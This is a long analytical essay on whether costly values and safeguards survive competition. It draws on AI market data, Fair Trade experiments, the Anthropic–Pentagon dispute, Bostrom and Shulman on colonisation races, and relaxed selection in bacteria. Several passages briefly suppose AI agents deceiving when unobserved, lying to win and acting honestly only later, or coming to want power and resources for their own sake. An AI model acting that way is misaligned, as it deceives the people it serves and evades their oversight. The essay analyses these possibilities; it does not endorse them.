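Part of the cost of switching providers during a long conversation is measurable. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less to reuse it, so a customer who moves loses the discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending the whole history to a new provider cost about 13 times as much as continuing with the old one for a history of 10,000 tokens, and 26 times as much for 200,000. When neither provider had the text in its cache, the new one was about 45% cheaper. A customer can therefore avoid this extra cost by switching at the start of a new conversation.

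Other switching costs matter less to customers with large bills. Suppose moving a product to another model takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, and the customer expects to use the new model for a year. For a customer that spends $50,000 a year, the move pays off only if the new model offers at least 10% better value. The threshold falls to 1% for a bill of $500,000 and 0.1% for a bill of $5 million. Large customers usually have more software to adapt, so the real threshold would fall less steeply. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, enough to pay for a great deal of engineering.

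*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, found that respondents typically used two or three assistants. About two thirds had used ChatGPT in the past six months. About 31% of the Claude users who answered the question had switched to it from another main assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. The survey is small, but it suggests that consumers can switch assistants easily. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models and that a new model's usage rises quickly, then settles within weeks.

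Firms can use several models without dividing the work equally, and most firms in the study by Demirer and colleagues gave nearly all of it to one model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests to hosted open models in late 2025 and found that some customers kept using older versions after their successors came out. The largest family of models received 32% of the demand, and the top five families together received 87%.

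Frequent changes of technical leadership are evidence against strong increasing returns in AI research so far. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks, and the market has become less concentrated. If a lead quickly produced further advantages, one company should have moved far ahead by now. Outside investment may be part of the reason none has, because it lets a company that is behind spend as much as if it were ahead. If that money became scarce, or if models did most of the work of building their successors, *p* could rise and a short lead could become permanent.

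Rapid growth also limits how much switching costs protect incumbents. New customers have no existing model to switch from, and if the number of customers doubles in a year, at least half of the customers at the end of the year chose their first model during it. A developer whose safeguard has a 1% cost might keep nearly all its existing customers and still lose many of the new ones. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar point about the 1880s, when most offices did not yet employ typists and a better keyboard could have won over people learning to type for the first time.

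### Protecting a company or a standard

Increasing returns protect a company's position, but they protect its values only as long as it chooses to keep them. A market leader whose customers can't easily leave can afford a safeguard that costs 1%, but it can also drop the safeguard without losing many of the customers who wanted it.

A safeguard that is part of a shared technical standard is harder to drop. Suppose a standard for connecting AI agents to banks and shops requires an agent to get permission before each payment, and this check costs the standard's users 1%. Once most banks and shops support the standard, an agent that skips the check can't deal with them. But if a standard without the check spreads first, an agent that uses the safer standard can't deal with most banks and shops.

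In Arthur's model, helping the safer standard is much cheaper early on. Suppose that each adopter adds one unit to a standard's value, that half the users prefer the safer standard by ten units and half prefer the other by ten, and that the safer standard's permission check reduces its value to every user by five units. From an equal start, the safer standard has a 25% chance of winning. A subsidy of five units per user raises this to 50%. Once the other standard is 200 adopters ahead, the same subsidy changes nobody's choice. Even users who prefer the safer standard would need a subsidy of more than 195 units each to choose it, and that figure rises by one unit with each new user of the other standard.

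## Demand from customers, regulators and partners

Buyers can also rescue a costly type, if they like what the cost pays for. Suppose that the expensive soup stock comes from farms that treat their hens well, and that the stalls using it put up a sign to say so. Some customers may now pay more or come more often. What matters for selection is then

net disadvantage = overhead cost − what other people pay for the value,

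with both measured as effects on growth per round. The other people may be customers, staff who accept lower wages, insurers who charge less, or partners who prefer to deal with the firm. If a value has an overhead of 5% and brings back 2% from customers, 1% in lower wages and 0.5% in cheaper insurance, its net disadvantage is 1.5%. Its share then takes about 300 rounds to fall from 50% to 1%, compared with 90 for the full 5%. If customers paid 4% instead of 2%, the value would be a 0.5% advantage and would spread.

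### Two ways to offset a 5% overhead

In the Cournot market with four firms, each unit costs 100 to make, and the safeguard is assumed to add 5 to that. The table shows how a price premium and a law can each remove this disadvantage.

| Situation | Profit of the firm with the safeguard | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay nothing extra for it | 256 | 441 |
| Buyers pay 5 more for that firm's product | 400 | 400 |
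| A law requires the safeguard of all four firms | 361 | 361 |

With the premium, the firm earns what it would have earned without the safeguard. Under the law, every firm earns about 10% less than if nobody had the safeguard, but none has an advantage. The price rises from 120 to 124, so buyers pay most of the cost. A firm that already has the safeguard gains 41% from the law while its rivals lose 18%, so it has a commercial reason to ask for regulation and they have a reason to resist it.

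### What shoppers pay for

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, measured such a premium in 26 shops of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The Fair Trade label certifies that farmers in developing countries received at least a minimum price. For four weeks, half the shops put it on the bins of two popular coffees, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour that named only the brand. The groups then swapped labels for another four weeks. This design separates the appeal of Fair Trade from the effect of any new label on the bin.

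The label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10% at unchanged prices. That increase would offset a 5% rise in unit cost if the price were about 55% above the original unit cost.

In a second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label in every shop, and half the shops charged a dollar more per pound, with a message that linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast, which normally cost $11.99, were 2% higher at the new price, although the data are also compatible with a fall of about 13%. Past price changes suggest that without the label the same increase would have cut sales by about a third. The other coffee, a blend that normally cost $10.99, lost 30% of its sales despite the label. If the extra dollar had only covered the cost of ethical sourcing, the seller would have kept its profit from buyers of the French Roast and lost 30% of its profit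 from buyers of the blend.

People say they would pay more than this. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said at least a dollar more. Fair Trade had just over 3% of the retail coffee market around that time. Some of the gap may exist because shops didn't stock it or buyers didn't know about it, but the people who stopped buying the blend could see the label. A company that relied on surveys to decide which values its customers would pay for would probably keep some that lose money.

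Earlier experiments had weaker designs. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, reported that a label about working conditions had a substantial positive effect in a New York shop. But they didn't test a meaningless label for comparison, and Hainmueller and colleagues argue that changes over time or differences between brands could have affected the result.

A small group of loyal buyers can sustain a value even if most people won't pay for it. If 3% of customers insist on the expensive soup, its share stops falling at about 3%, because stalls selling cheaper soup can't win those customers at any price. The stalls that serve them must still cover their fixed costs. A coffee roaster can survive on a small share of the market, but a company that must train a leading AI model may need far more customers.

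### Investors who avoid a product

Investors can make it expensive for a company to *lack* a value. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied "sin stocks", the shares of companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Institutions held about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. The difference came from investors that outsiders can easily criticise, such as pension funds and universities, while mutual funds held as much as usual. Relative to measures such as book value, sin stocks were 15% to 20% cheaper than other stocks. A company that sells new shares at that discount has to issue 18% to 25% more of them to raise the same amount.

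These shares returned about 3% a year more than comparable ones, so investors who avoided them on principle gave up some return. The loss was small because these companies are a small part of the stock market. If the shares would have made up 3% of an investor's portfolio, avoiding them cost about 0.09% a year, leaving aside the loss of diversification. At that rate, these investors would take about 5,000 years to fall from half of the total wealth to 1%.

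Later research questions whether disapproval caused the extra returns. Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, describes a study by Richey in which vice stocks beat standard predictions by between 2.5% and 2.9% a year. The gap fell to 0.1% when the predictions also accounted for companies' profitability and investment. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi reached the same conclusion in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). If they are right, these companies' shares did well because selling alcohol, tobacco and gambling is a good business, and the investors who stayed away did little to raise the companies' cost of capital. Hong and Kacperczyk also cite research which found that the boycott of companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid had little discernible effect on their value.

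The evidence from shoppers is stronger than the evidence from investors because Hainmueller and colleagues randomly chose which shops displayed the label, whereas researchers studying investors cannot randomly choose which companies engage in vice.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which was using Anthropic's Claude models, penalized the company over the limits it wanted on military use. Negotiations over military access broke down after Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to name the company a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a supplier. He made the formal decision on 3 March, under two separate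 laws. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called the move unprecedented and noted that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

Anthropic sued the following Monday. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes estimates that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the court. He said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from work for the department alone, and that the effect on the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars". Hundreds of millions would be less than about 6% of the roughly $16 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of the year. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about 18%. These estimates may be too high, because Anthropic wanted to show the court how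 badly the decision would hurt it.

Most of the difference between the two estimates depends on how other customers interpret the ban. A defence contractor could use a different model for its military work and keep Claude for everything else. If running two models is too much trouble, or if the contractor wants to be cautious, it may drop Claude entirely, and Anthropic then loses non-military sales too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told customers the law was too narrow to affect work unrelated to Pentagon contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reported that some of the company's backers were nevertheless worried about damage to its brand.

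The dispute also attracted customers. According to an article by Barbara Booth on LightSource, Claude overtook ChatGPT and became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, a day after the dispute became public. The ranking doesn't show how many new users kept using Claude or paid for it. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026, but its coding tools account for much of that, and nobody knows how much the company would have earned without the dispute. It is therefore unclear from the available evidence whether the two restrictions were a net cost or a net gain for Anthropic.

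The courts have disagreed about the ban. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted unlawfully under one of the two laws. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the judges accepted that the first law requires a bad motive but held that the second does not.

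The government's evidence included Claude's refusal, on one occasion, to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority's decision depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. The ruling lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

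In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the same court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

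Whatever the courts decide, a buyer that wants a model to carry out every lawful order will pay more for one without Anthropic's restrictions. If such customers account for a tenth of a company's revenue and all leave, the remaining customers must spend 11% more to replace the lost revenue. Such a company may gain more from finding customers who share its values than from making its safeguards cheaper.

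### Rules that bind every rival

A law can protect a safeguard that no customer wants to pay for. The EU's AI Act requires every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These requirements began to apply in August 2025. A company can't legally gain an advantage in the EU by avoiding the cost of complying.

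Breaking the law may still be profitable if the penalty is small or detection is unlikely. For most sizeable companies, the maximum fine under these rules is 3% of worldwide annual revenue. If a required safeguard costs 1% of revenue a year, a company that cares only about money would comply if it expected at least a one-in-three chance each year of paying the full fine. If the safeguard costs 5%, paying the full fine every year would be cheaper than complying. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which would usually cost far more than the fine.

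The same legal duty can also take a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. Illinois SB 315, for example, requires audits of the developers it covers, and the price of an audit need not rise in proportion to a company's size. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 2% at one with $100 million. A rule meant to protect a safeguard from competition could therefore drive out small companies that already had the safeguard. Exempting small companies avoids this, but it gives those without the safeguard a cost advantage until they grow past the limit.

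Voluntary agreements put weaker pressure on rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. A company that stops paying for the controls saves as much money as it would have without the accord. The accord can discourage this only if a company that publicly broke it would lose customers, staff or political support.

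### Values that buyers can't check

Economists distinguish three kinds of product quality by when a buyer can judge them. Shoppers can see a coffee's price before they buy it and learn its taste when they drink it, but they can never tell from the coffee itself whether the farmer received a fair price. This third kind is called a *credence attribute*. As Hainmueller and colleagues point out, a competitor can claim such an attribute without paying for it, so honest producers may go out of business. An independent certificate helps because shoppers can see it before they buy.

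Many values of an AI company or model are credence attributes. A business customer can read a supplier's security certificate and published safety policy, but can't easily check whether a model would deceive someone when nobody is looking. Suppose a company has two safeguards, each with an overhead of 2%, and customers pay 3% extra for the first but can't observe the second. The table compares three types of company.

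| Type of company | Overhead | Premium | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the visible one | 2% | 3% | +1% |
| Both | 4% | 3% | −1% |

The company with only the visible safeguard does best. A larger premium for the visible safeguard doesn't protect the unobserved one, which still has a net cost of 2%. Customers could see companies become more careful by every measure available to them while the values they can't measure disappear. Publishing incidents, protecting staff who report wrongdoing and letting outsiders test models would all help, because they make more of a company's conduct visible to the people who might pay for it.

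Demand can also change suddenly. The Pentagon began removing Claude within weeks of the dispute. A premium that depends on a news story may fade just as quickly.

### Bostrom's plan to change what competition rewards

Bostrom proposed changing the rewards across a whole civilisation by taxing the types that have lost what people value and subsidising those that still have it, until the subsidised types could compete. This would protect uploads that still enjoy conversation and play from those that only work.

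The tax can be fairly small. Suppose that the valued type has an overhead of 5% per round and that the tax pays for the whole subsidy. The two types then grow equally fast if the tax on the lean type is

5% × the valued type's share of the population.

When the two types are equal in number, a 2.5% tax on one funds a 2.5% subsidy for the other. This spreads the overhead across both types without removing it, so the whole population grows 2.5% less per round than a population of only lean types.

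For this reason Bostrom thought that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could keep such a policy going. A singleton could be a democratic world government. If one country taxed its lean types and another didn't, the second would grow faster and eventually dominate. In the example, the taxing country would fall from half of the two countries' combined size to 1% in about 180 rounds.

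That calculation assumes that the untaxed country can grow without the other's cooperation. But countries trade with each other, and a large market can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, as the EU does with the AI Act. A company that earns 20% of its profit in the EU does better to adopt a safeguard that would reduce its total profit by 5% than to leave. The law preserves the safeguard outside the EU only if the company sells the same product everywhere, rather than cheaply making a second version without the safeguard for other markets.

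Countries can also act together without a world government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out was costly too. AI may be a harder case, because affordable substitutes for the chemicals became available, whereas a government may believe that a lead in AI will decide a war. An agreement on AI would also have to cover software, which crosses borders more easily than chemicals do.

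Even without an agreement, a slower-growing country may survive if defence is easier than attack. Its share of the world economy would shrink, but its neighbours could not easily take its land or force it to change its laws. Bostrom's argument is stronger over very long periods, and in a future where the fastest growers can claim most of the available resources first.

A singleton that subsidised valued traits would need to know which agents had them, because an agent could fake them to collect the subsidy, just as a company can advertise a safeguard it doesn't use. If the singleton rewarded the wrong traits, no independent country would be left to show that another policy worked better. Its officials would also compete for power, and that competition might favour people who cared less about the values the policy was meant to protect.

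## Agents that compete first and pay the cost later

Bostrom's tax and subsidy would protect agents whose values put them at a disadvantage while they compete. Some agents may not need this protection, because they can behave like their most efficient rivals until the competition is over and act on their values afterwards. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this argument to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman on space colonisation.

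### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two advanced civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could put off producing welfare until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

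Both civilisations would send out probes that settle at a star, build more probes and send them to other stars. Such a probe needs an AI system, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. A Eudaimonian probe also needs instructions to start producing welfare once the race is over, or to obey later orders. Shulman suggested that these instructions might add one part in a billion to the data. Because engines, fuel and machinery would weigh far more than the data, the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

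At that rate, the Eudaimonians fall 0.01 light-years behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years. Near the speed of light, this is a delay of about four days. Meteorite impacts, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would cause much larger differences by chance.

In an unbounded universe, even this penalty would let the Locusts take nearly all the stars. After a trillion trillion light-years, they would be a trillion light-years ahead and would have surrounded the Eudaimonians. But our universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch them. Shulman put the farthest a probe could reach at a few billion light-years, which is too short a distance for a tiny penalty to add up to a large lead.

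A rough calculation shows how large a penalty the Eudaimonians could bear. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, each can reach 10 billion light-years in every direction, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

| Eudaimonian speed penalty | What the Eudaimonians get |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.96% of the reachable universe |
| One part in 10 billion | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
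| 0.1% | a sphere about 10,000 light-years across |
| 1% | a sphere about 1,000 light-years across |
| 10% | a sphere about 95 light-years across |

(These figures ignore chance and the expansion of space during the journey. They also assume that probes can fly past stars the other side has settled.)

The penalty becomes serious at about one part in a billion, which is the starting distance divided by the length of the race. Shulman's figure is a thousand times smaller than this threshold. A penalty of 0.1% is a million times larger than the threshold, and would leave the Eudaimonians with a region about a tenth as wide as the Milky Way.

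If both civilisations started from the same solar system and nothing went wrong, the Locusts would reach every star first, but never by more than four days. Shulman's conclusion would then depend entirely on chance differences in arrival times. If those differences were years long, each side would still get close to half the stars.

### Carrying a value and acting on it

Shulman's one part in a billion is a *carrying cost*, the cost of having a value at all. An *acting cost* is what an agent gives up by following the value while it competes, for example by spending resources on welfare or refusing to do something harmful but profitable.

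The cost of having a value may be more than the cost of storing the instructions, because somebody first has to work out what the instructions should be. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates the difficulty of giving an AI system good values from any disadvantage of the values themselves. If the Eudaimonians needed an extra year to specify their goals before launch, their share in the example would fall from 50% to about 45%. This is a level cost because the delay doesn't grow, but it would reduce their share far more than storing the extra data would.

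The argument also applies to acting costs that an agent can postpone. Suppose that two AI agents each earn 5% a round on their capital, and one gives 1% of its capital to a good cause every round. After 100 rounds, it has given away about 12 times its starting capital and has 48 times left. The agent that gives nothing has 131 times its starting capital. If it has the same values and was only waiting, it can now give away more than twice the first agent's donations and remaining capital combined. Waiting is less attractive if the people it wants to help need the money now, because some of them may die before the 100 rounds are over.

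An agent can't postpone following a value that forbids certain means. If it lies to win a contract today and plans to be honest after it has won the market, it has already broken a rule against lying. An agent that only wants there to be fewer lies in the long run could accept that plan, but one that refuses to lie itself would have to reject it and would remain at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasts, however patient it is.

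The same distinction applies to an AI company. It can postpone donating its profits until it is secure, but it can't postpone testing a model that millions of people are about to use, because the tests are supposed to protect those people. A company may also never be secure enough to stop competing, since a new rival can always appear, whereas the race between Shulman's civilisations has a definite end.

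### Hanson's colonisation frontier

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large part of the universe, but pointed out that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has enough of it.

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the edge of a wave of colonists a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone, that useful resources are concentrated in "oases" such as stars, and that nobody can coordinate the whole frontier. Colonists send "seeds" to an oasis, use its resources to grow, and then launch more seeds. To find the fastest strategy, he values a new colony only by the colonies its seeds will go on to found:

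value of a colony = largest achievable sum of (chance that a seed succeeds × value of the colony it founds).

Nothing else a colony does with its resources adds to this value. At the leading edge, colonists therefore spend almost nothing on luxuries and don't care what state they leave an oasis in. They launch new seeds when growth at the oasis starts to slow. Colonists with slower strategies fall behind and disappear from the edge.

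If all the colonists far behind the edge kept trying to catch up, they would leave mostly wrecked seeds and abandoned colonies. But they have so little chance of catching up that a lineage could divert a tiny fraction of its resources at these oases and stay competitive at the front. A few colonists who stayed put could repopulate the whole region. Hanson says that competition selects against leaving such settlers "only weakly", so their behaviour could be almost arbitrary.

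This supports Shulman, since it means that values could shape most of the settled universe while having very little effect on who wins the race. It also gives the Eudaimonians a reason not to wait too long to settle, because colonists who settle earlier can claim more of the deserted oases nearby. Eudaimonians who kept all their resources in the race until the last galaxy might find that others had already settled the places behind them, so they would do better to leave a few settlers along the way. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that the model's assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

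The colonists also have to keep what they have claimed. In Hanson's model, even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to capture it, although an attacker may have enough resources to destroy it. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might rule out some very long-term plans, such as saving a star's energy for trillions of years to use it more efficiently, but the Eudaimonians could still use the energy quickly.

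Assadi describes a strong defensive advantage as one of three ways for humanity to escape competitive pressure, along with world government and strong coordination between states. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would be easier in space. In the comments on his talk, one reader gives this about an 80% chance, mainly because attackers have to cross large distances. The reader adds that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, in which case their owners would have to use less efficient ones or put a lot of resources into defence. If a civilisation had to use 90% of its resources for defence permanently, it would have only a tenth of what it had won left for the things it values.

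### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, extended Shulman's argument beyond space. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want them for. Selection would therefore favour patience over selfishness, as it does among investors in complete markets.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive but doubts that they would dominate. Companies, armies and rich people who want power for themselves can plan carefully too, and a selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. He also expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because it comes from emotions rather than from a long-term plan.

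Christiano later named the general idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. In Carlsmith's version, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. The name comes from a proof about games in which one player could use any winning strategy the other had. Suppose a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gain resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make with them.

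Impatience only partly undermines the assumption. Suppose people and an AI system each start with half of all resources. If people spend 60% of theirs on the present and the AI system spends nothing, people have only 29% of what is left for the future. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, but it would be a growth cost if people kept spending a larger share of their resources than the AI system every round.

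Carlsmith lists several other ways the assumption can fail. Some agents refuse to lie or steal. Some strategies involve suffering or tyranny, and are bad in themselves for anyone who cares about those things. An agent may have to protect people who are easy to hurt, such as biological humans. Its rivals may save money by not caring whether their values change, or may hold values that are easier to persuade others to adopt. They may also gain time by not stopping to consider whether they are making a mistake.

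These exceptions are mostly acting costs that agents can't postpone. Rules against lying and cruelty apply from the start, people need protection during the competition, and a civilisation that expands first and reflects later may do things it can't undo. The assumption therefore holds best for agents that care only about the final result, and worst for agents with the kinds of scruples that Hendrycks discusses.

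Locusts pose a further difficulty because they have nothing to save resources for. Carlsmith imagines them burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. In the earlier example, a 1% penalty would leave the Eudaimonians with a sphere only 1,000 light-years across, so they would have to burn galaxies too. They would keep their share of the universe, but much less of the universe would be left. Two civilisations that both wanted to use the galaxies could agree not to burn them, but locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement.

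Shulman answers that burning resources becomes less useful as the universe fills up. A head start matters less when few galaxies are left to claim, and there is no reason to burn the last ones. How much of the resources survives depends on how early the Eudaimonians can stop burning them. Carlsmith also admits that Locusts are a convenient choice of opponent, because he can pick whichever values would do best. Real competition might never produce anything quite like them.

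### Which values expand fastest

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect to find those values in the civilisations that control the most territory. A civilisation that wants to spread for its own sake will probably expand faster than one that objects to polluting space. The essay treats this as obvious but leaves open how strong the effect would be, since Shulman's argument suggests that many values lead to nearly the same behaviour during the race to expand.

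One reader of the essay compares technological progress to climbing a mountain to explain when refusing certain means would be fatal. If there are many routes to the summit, a civilisation that won't create suffering can take another one, but if every route requires suffering, it never reaches the top and others defeat it. The acting cost of a rule therefore depends on how good the best permitted alternative is.

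Patient agents don't necessarily have good values either. *Should we expect the future to be good* models a population in which 1% are careful altruists who think long-term, 0.2% are fanatics and the rest think only about the short term. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and the others at 1. The altruists rise to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over. According to the essay, it would be surprising if one group of fanatics kept such an advantage forever. But fanatics may be quicker to seize power and break rules, while people who worry about the distant future have more reasons to hesitate.

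The values that survive may be partly familiar to us. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values came from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources barely support them. Carlsmith thinks a world of Locusts could contain intelligence and perhaps consciousness, because building spaceships takes advanced minds. He still considers such a world dangerous enough to be worth preventing.

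*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* predicts more selection within civilisations than between them, unless a civilisation fixes its values early. This is a problem for the Eudaimonians, because some of their probes could acquire altered goals on the way and never stop expanding. Shulman thought error-correcting codes would make accidental changes extremely rare. But goals can also change without copying errors, because, as Carlsmith points out, agents can come to want power and resources for their own sake after pursuing them as a means to something else. A civilisation that spent billions of years gathering resources might no longer want to use them for anything but further expansion.

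## Loss of traits that nothing maintains

The Eudaimonians could lose their goals over billions of years even if keeping them created no competitive disadvantage. Something similar could happen in the soup market. Suppose every stall keeps a free printed list of ingredients for customers with allergies, but no such customer has come for years. Each spring, one new tenant in a thousand forgets to copy the list. Stalls without a list earn exactly as much as the others, so competition doesn't correct the mistake. Hardly anybody writes a new list because nobody misses the old one, so eventually no stall has one.

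Biologists call it *relaxed selection* when the pressure that maintained a trait weakens or ends. Suppose the food stalls in a market keep allergen lists. While customers with allergies come every week, a stall that loses its list also loses business, so fewer tenants copy that stall. Once those customers stop coming, random changes to the lists build up, and most random changes to a working trait damage it. A value can therefore disappear from a competitive market even if holding it puts nobody at a disadvantage.

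### How long an unused trait lasts

Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, modelled the loss of an organism's ability to adjust when its environment changes. Such an ability may be useless for thousands of generations and then save its holder's life. In the model, mutations disable it at a rate *m* per generation, and an organism without it has an advantage *s*. While the environment stays the same, the expected time until the whole population has lost the ability depends mainly on the term

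1 / (*m* + *s*/2).

The term includes only half the cost because a cost matters only when some competitors lack the trait. A carrier's disadvantage rises from about zero, when nearly all its neighbours have the trait, to the full *s*, when nearly all of them lack it. It averages about *s*/2 over the whole period, whereas mutations disable the trait at the same rate throughout.

The cost is therefore the main cause of loss only if *s* is more than 2*m*. If *m* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.0001, the term is 952 generations, and removing the cost would raise it only to 1,000. If *s* is instead 0.01, the term is 167 generations, and the cost accounts for five sixths of the rate of loss.

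| Cost per round | 1/(*m* + *s*/2), with *m* = 0.001 | Part of the loss due to the cost | Trait must be needed at least once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 rounds | 0% | 420 rounds |
| 0.01% | 952 | 5% | 390 |
| 0.1% | 667 | 33% | 250 |
| 1% | 167 | 83% | 60 |
| 10% | 20 | 98% | 9 |

The last column comes from another part of the model, in which the environment changes at random, on average θ times per generation, and each change kills every individual that lacks the ability. Masel, King and Maughan found that a single large population keeps the ability for at least 100 million generations on average if

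τ > 18/θ,

where τ is the expected time to loss in a constant environment. The population has to need the trait about 18 times in the period it would take to lose it through disuse. The number is so high because one long quiet spell is enough to lose the trait for good. If changes come at random, the chance that a quiet spell lasts 18 times as long as the average is about one in 66 million. (The column uses a rough estimate of τ for a population of a million, which is about seven or eight times the term in the second column.)

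τ depends only weakly on population size, rising with its logarithm. If the trait costs nothing, a population of a billion takes only about twice as long to lose it as a population of a million. Population size has more effect on whether selection can remove a small cost than on how long an unused trait lasts.

Dividing the population into separate groups helps much more. The condition falls to τ > 1.3/θ, so for the same τ the trait can survive about fourteen times as long between uses. A group that has lost the ability dies out at the next change, and survivors from a group that still has the ability can take its place. In the soup market, one neighbouring town where people still ask about allergies could reintroduce the lists.

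### Decay and selection in laboratory bacteria

Biologists have measured the formula's *m* and *s* for a few traits. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a tough, dormant spore when food runs out. Sporulation requires many genes, so many different mutations can disable it. *Mutations Leading to Loss of Sporulation Ability in Bacillus subtilis* (Masel and Maughan, 2007) reports a rate of 0.003 disabling mutations per generation in a population with an unusually high mutation rate. At that rate, a cost would have to exceed 0.6% per generation to matter more than mutational decay.

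Researchers grew five populations of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* for 6,000 generations in a rich medium that suppressed spore formation. In *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) compared the resulting loss of the ability to form spores with simulations. Mutational decay alone was enough to explain the loss in four of the five populations.

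Selection may still have played a part in those four. Maughan and Nicholson (2011), in *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution*, report that a small-colony variant swept through four of the populations between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Broken sporulation genes could have spread along with that variant, which would have sped up the loss of sporulation even if the loss itself gave no advantage.

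Selection can also act on the trait directly. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, frequently transferred the same species to fresh medium. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling until the experiment ended after eleven, with similar changes in every replicate. Decay without selection is rarely that quick or uniform. Selection probably acted against sporulation because spores are slower to start growing when fresh food arrives. Copying even a gene that a cell never switches on takes a little energy, so selection could also favor losing unused genes. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* treats the relative importance of decay and selection in nature as an open question.

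The clearest comparison comes from twelve populations of *E. coli* that have lived on glucose as their only intended food since 1988. All twelve lost the ability to use another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations. Mutants that had lost this ability were 1% to 2% fitter, and they arose at a rate, *m*, of about 0.00005 per generation. The cost of keeping the ability was 100 to 200 times the threshold of 2*m*, so selection was plainly the main cause of the loss.

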